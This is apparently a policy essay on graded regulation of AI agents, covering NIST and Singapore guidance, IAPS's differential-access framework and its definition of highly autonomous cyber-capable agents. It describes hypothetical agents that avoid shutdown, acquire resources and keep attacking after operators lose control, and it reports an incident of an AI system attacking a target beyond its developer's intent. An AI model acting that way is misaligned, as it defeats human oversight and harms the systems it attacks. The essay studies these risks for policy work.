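The guide ends with open questions about how to share the benefits of agents, how to anticipate their political and economic effects, and what role agents should play in governing other agents. The most important one for graded regulation is how to evaluate an agent's performance and risks as it becomes more autonomous and complex. Without good evaluations, a regulator could still limit payments or tools, but could not reliably impose duties based on capability.

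### What governments have done since

The US and Singapore have since worked on several measures like those in the guide, though the overlap doesn't show that IAPS influenced them. Both governments have relied on voluntary guidance.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. For the standards part, NIST produces "voluntary guidelines", according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

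The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project on how organizations could identify agents, authorize their actions and link those actions to a human user. They use a categorical test to exclude systems that use only a language model and its training data. Within that scope, they want access systems to manage actions ranging from human-approved to fully autonomous. They also ask whether an agent's permissions can change when it gets new tools, and how to give it only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

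The first phase would cover agents inside businesses but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the freelance writer in the guide's story, whose email came from a stranger's agent. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal received over 600 formal responses. In late October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity.

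Singapore has published more detailed advice. On January 22, 2026, its minister for digital development announced a framework for organizations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

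The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a unique identity for each agent and a gradual rollout with monitoring. It also separates an agent's autonomy from its action space. The action space is smallest when an agent can only use sandboxed tools, and grows when the agent can reach internal and then external systems, or change data as well as read it. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people supervise it. The framework has four levels of supervision, adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At the approver level, for example, an agent needs permission for a payment "above a predefined amount". This is essentially the guide's transaction limit, and neither document gives a figure.

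Singapore's framework connects degrees of agency to risk more directly than the guide does. IMDA treats autonomy and task complexity as factors that make errors more likely, while access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions affect how much harm an error does. But the framework does not assign scores or set cut-offs, and each organization decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

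In May 2026 IMDA published an updated version that uses feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that organizations use a central system to issue and track cryptographically verifiable identities for agents. It also proposes checking human sign-off by recording how often people reject an agent's requests and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections may mean that people are approving requests without properly reviewing them.

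The update includes an example of graded rules in use. Dayos, a software company, replaced its IT help desk system with an agent. It rated each type of request by the severity of a possible mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
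| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

The tiers apply to tasks rather than to agents, so Dayos did not need to decide how agentic its agent was overall. The same agent can act freely on one request and not at all on the next. According to IMDA, the change saved the company $121,000 a year in license fees, but the account gives no error rates, so it doesn't show that the tiers made the agent safe. Some of the classifications are also questionable. Access requests are in the lowest tier and permission modifications in the highest, although granting someone access often means changing their permissions. If the agent gave an attacker access,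 Dayos could revoke it later, but the attacker might already have copied the company's data.

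## IAPS's later reports on cyber-capable agents, 2025 to 2026

After the field guide, IAPS wrote about agents mainly as a cybersecurity problem. An agent that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful both to the hospital and to a criminal trying to break in, so removing this ability would hurt defenders as well as attackers. IAPS therefore looked first at who should have access to this ability.

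### Differential access

Later in 2025, in *Asymmetry by Design*, IAPS turned the field guide's idea of staged access into a general strategy. Differential access means shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities, so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The framework is for AI developers, who choose among three approaches:

- **Promote Access:** for lower-risk capabilities, the developer offers open access and encourages defenders to adopt them.
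- **Manage Access:** for medium-risk capabilities, the developer controls distribution and gives priority to certain defenders.
- **Deny by Default:** for the highest-risk capabilities, only a few selected defenders get access.

The choice of approach depends mostly on the model's capability. The developer rates the model from 0 (no cybersecurity skills) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state) in several areas and uses the highest rating. For example, the developer should treat a model that scores 2 at detecting intrusions and 5 at finding unknown software flaws as a 5. This is cautious, but it could deny a small hospital a good intrusion detector because of a skill the hospital would never use. IAPS suggests that developers could release derived tools with reduced capabilities, which would help in such cases.

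Access then depends on who the user is. Developers assess how securely a defender can use the model (its maturity) and how much other people depend on the defender (its criticality). In IAPS's sample tiers for managed access, a maker of operating systems gets the full model with minimal safeguards. A security startup gets a version that can show that a flaw is exploitable but cannot plan a detailed attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.

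IAPS doesn't give autonomy its own rating, but autonomy matters indirectly, because only users in the top tier may use the model to automate a whole attack, and because scaffolding can raise a model's capability at little cost. IAPS tells developers to account for later scaffolding when they rate a model, since rating the model without it could lead them to choose too permissive an approach.

IAPS describes the three approaches as a continuum and does not say which ratings belong to which approach. The boundary is clearest for the highest ratings. In *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, Christopher Covino and Shaun Ee reserve Deny by Default for "nation-state level capabilities", which would correspond to ratings of 5 and 6. IAPS leaves developers to draw the line between promoting and managing access, although they have a commercial interest in where they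 draw it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since chosen different levels of access, which the framework permits because its continuum has no cut-offs. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that the leading labs were converging on selective access. But some of the IAPS researchers behind the framework wrote in Lawfare that Anthropic had restricted access to a small group, while OpenAI argued for wider distribution with graduated safeguards. Capability alone does not explain the difference. According to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks, yet OpenAI's program was less restricted.

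Covino and Ee wrote their memo after the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. They asked the government to evaluate models' cyber capabilities, fund defensive research, publish technical guidance, reward developers who prioritize critical defenders, and help organizations adopt the tools. These recommendations would not require developers to restrict their models.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

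IAPS set an explicit threshold in March 2026. Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, defined a class of AI systems, HACCAs for short, that can run a sustained cyber campaign from start to finish without human supervision. A HACCA needs two sets of capabilities:

- **Operational:** it can keep itself running, which includes acquiring computing power and money, coordinating copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.
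- **Offensive:** it can carry out attacks with several stages against well-defended networks over a long period.

Ee and colleagues measure skill with five categories of cyber operation borrowed from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. An agent must at least match the third category to count as a HACCA.

| Category | Typical actor | Resources for one operation | Could be a HACCA? |
|---|---|---|---|
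| OC1 | Amateur | 1 person for several days, $1,000 | No |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 person for several weeks, $10,000 | No |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate | 10 people for several months, $1 million | Yes |
| OC4 | State such as Iran or North Korea | 100 people, $10 million | Yes |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, $1 billion | Yes |

Ee and colleagues give two reasons for starting at OC3. Groups at this level can do serious damage to well-defended targets, as in the 2021 attack on the US fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline. States would also want such systems for espionage or sabotage. They require unsupervised operation because a HACCA whose operators lost control of it could keep attacking on its own, which an ordinary hacking tool could not do. They consider this unlikely with early HACCAs.

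As written, the definition sets a cut-off on a graded scale. The systems that meet it range from the equivalent of a criminal gang to the equivalent of a major intelligence agency.

The boundary of the HACCA category is unclear in practice. RAND's categories are based on numbers of people and dollars, so an evaluator would have to judge what size of human team an AI system was equivalent to. Ee and colleagues give the length of a campaign as "weeks to months" in one place and "weeks to years" in another. They also describe "early HACCA-like systems" and partial versions that still need people to obtain infrastructure, but they allow the operators of a true HACCA to provide its infrastructure too. Whether a system is a HACCA therefore has to depend on what it could do unaided, and investigators who see only the aftermath of an attack may be unable to tell.

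The forecast in the report shows how much depends on the exact line. As a rough target, Ee and colleagues use tasks that take a human expert a month (about 192 hours), with a 50% success rate. They make two estimates:

- **Software engineering:** GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could manage tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, and at seven months each these would end in late 2028.
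- **Cyber tasks:** models could manage 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours takes 7.2 doublings, and at eight months each these would end in the second quarter of 2030.

If the target were six months of work instead of one, both dates would be one and a half to two years later. A faster trend would make them earlier. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a UK government assessment that cyber capabilities now double every four months. At that rate, the 7.2 doublings would take about 29 months and end in late 2027.

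The 50% success rate is equally debatable. Some steps in an attack allow only one attempt, so an attacker may need a higher rate, and GPT-5.2's figure falls to 55 minutes at 80% success. But an attacker who can retry easily may need a rate much lower than 50%. Ee and colleagues discuss both problems and call their dates a "suggestive sketch".

### HACCAs and the field guide's traits

A HACCA would rank high on all three of the field guide's traits, but it must also meet two conditions that the guide does not include.

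| Field guide | What a HACCA must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Goal and environmental complexity | Run long campaigns against well-defended networks |
| Directness of impact | Act from start to finish without human supervision |
| Adaptability | Change its approach as defenders respond |
| No counterpart | Match the skill of about ten experienced hackers |
| No counterpart | Sustain its own operations |

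The term HACCA combines a high degree of agency with a dangerous skill. A system that ran a mail-order business alone for a year might be just as agentic as a HACCA without being one.

The definition also avoids the problem of how to weight the guide's traits when adding them up. A HACCA has to reach a minimum on every requirement, so skill at hacking cannot make up for an inability to work unsupervised. For the same reason, Ee and colleagues expect HACCAs to become feasible only when the slowest-improving capability reaches its minimum.

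A system must meet every criterion to count as a HACCA, so a dangerous system can fall outside the definition. IAPS describes the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and executed an attack "end-to-end". Ee and colleagues had this kind of autonomy in mind, but a HACCA must also be able to sustain a campaign for weeks. A law that applied only to HACCAs might therefore not have covered the agents involved. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that less capable systems can also change cybersecurity, and chose their threshold because of the new risks above it.

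### Rules for HACCAs

Ee and colleagues make seven recommendations and present them as independent options:

- **Understanding the threat:** track the progress and spread of HACCAs, and update the ways in which companies and governments share information about incidents.
- **Defending against it:** fund research into countermeasures, protect critical services, and tighten controls on access to models, computing power and finance.
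- **Deploying HACCAs responsibly:** fund research into safeguards, and set legal and policy limits on development and use.

Some of the duties they discuss would begin at the threshold. For example, governments could require anyone who develops or deploys a HACCA to produce an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Governments could also make strong security a condition of their contracts. These rules are categorical because they would apply to even the weakest HACCA but not to a system just below the threshold.

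Other limits depend on the operation. High-risk offensive operations might need approval from a president or minister, based on a documented risk assessment. When a HACCA's mission is to destroy physical systems, a human should monitor it and be able to override it. States should not use HACCAs against targets such as hospitals, energy grids or nuclear command systems. The rules for an agent could therefore change from one mission to the next, but they would be the same for an OC3 system and an OC5 system with the same target.

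The monitoring rule would be hard to follow. Ee and colleagues expect operators to deploy many HACCAs without regular contact, because communication makes an agent easier to detect. The main safeguards would then be onboard monitoring and an automatic shutdown. A government that followed the rule could not use an agent that is out of contact to destroy a physical system.

Private companies may also complicate the approval rule. In Just Security, an IAPS researcher points out that a new US program for private companies to conduct cyber operations on the government's behalf does not exclude long-running agents. Ee and colleagues warn that contractors often work under weaker oversight than government agencies. A rule requiring a minister to approve high-risk operations would need to cover contractors explicitly.

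### Policy requests after Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected organizations access to it through Project Glasswing. In their memo soon afterwards, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that access alone will not protect most defenders. Glasswing's 12 launch partners were large technology firms, and federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. Mythos also cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital that learned of a flaw might still be unable to fix it, because its systems have to run all day.

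They ask the US government for three things:

- **A federal access strategy:** officials would identify where advanced models could help most, then negotiate agreements with developers on behalf of agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators.
- **Safer government software:** agencies would use AI to find and fix flaws in software for which the government itself is responsible.
- **Automated defense:** the government would develop standards and test autonomous penetration testing, in which an agent attacks a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

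The third request is hard to reconcile with any rule that simply tightens as agency rises. An autonomous penetration tester might score as high as a malicious agent on all three of the guide's traits, since it pursues a complex goal, acts directly and adapts to what it finds, but the tester has permission. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want defenders to automate complex work like this, not just report writing, so strict limits on highly agentic systems could slow the adoption they recommend. A regulator could still impose safeguards on such tools, but it would have to consider who was using them and on whose network.

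In May, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) published *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*. They write that agents change the speed, scale, cost and "operational autonomy" of cyberattacks. They consider autonomy perhaps the most significant of these, but set no threshold for it. One of their basic questions for investigators is which activity is agentic and which is human-directed. In their main example, a campaign against about 30 organizations that Anthropic detected in September 2025, AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work and people did the rest. A record of which decisions people made would describe such a case better than a yes-or-no label.

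They also expect attackers to divide their work among models from several companies. Each model might do only a small, apparently harmless task, even if the whole operation was highly autonomous. A regulator that rated each model separately could miss this, and so could a company that saw only its own part of the activity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want governments and industry to plan an international exchange where model providers and cloud companies can share warnings.

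Most of their 12 recommendations concern standards, research and funding. The strongest is that governments "require and/or incentivize" owners and operators of critical infrastructure to use agent IDs. This is narrower than the requirement mentioned in the field guide, which would cover every agent. It depends on where an agent is used, so a simple scheduling agent at a power company might need an ID while a much more powerful one at an advertising agency would not. A power company that can recognize its legitimate agents should find it easier to notice attackers' agents, even if those carry no ID.

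Later in 2026, IAPS returned to penetration testing in *Preparing for Offensive Cyber Agents*. It called for federal pilots of AI-enabled testing to help critical but under-resourced defenders, such as public utilities and hospitals. The report defines offensive cyber agents as "AI systems that autonomously carry out attacks". The definition is categorical and sets no minimum skill level, so it includes many systems too weak to be HACCAs. That breadth is harmless in a program that offers help, because hospitals need protection from mediocre attackers too. IAPS has also proposed honeypots, which are decoys inside a computer system, to catch agents that take unauthorized actions.

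### A new category or a graded scale?

The best evidence that IAPS now distinguishes agents by kind rather than degree is the HACCA, a named class with a minimum standard and some duties specific to it. According to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, Brianna Rosen and Kraprayoon argue that autonomous cyber agents are a "fundamentally new category of national security threat". The distinction between a tool and an independent attacker also sounds like a difference in kind.

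More evidence suggests that IAPS still treats agency as a matter of degree. *Asymmetry by Design* has a capability scale from 0 to 6 and three approaches that form a continuum. The HACCA threshold is a point on RAND's scale, and Ee and colleagues define a system's degree of autonomy by the length of the tasks it can handle. The same system can even go from being a tool to being an independent attacker if its operators lose control of it. Rosen and Kraprayoon's phrase describes a threat, which can be new even if it has no sharp boundary.

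The second reading fits the reports better, although IAPS has changed what it grades. The field guide ranks systems by how agentic they are, whatever they are used for. The later scales mostly measure how much a system can do in cyberspace, and they count autonomy because it lets an attacker do more with fewer people. This focus makes the later scales easier to connect to a particular harm, but they offer little help with an agent that manages pensions or schedules chemotherapy.
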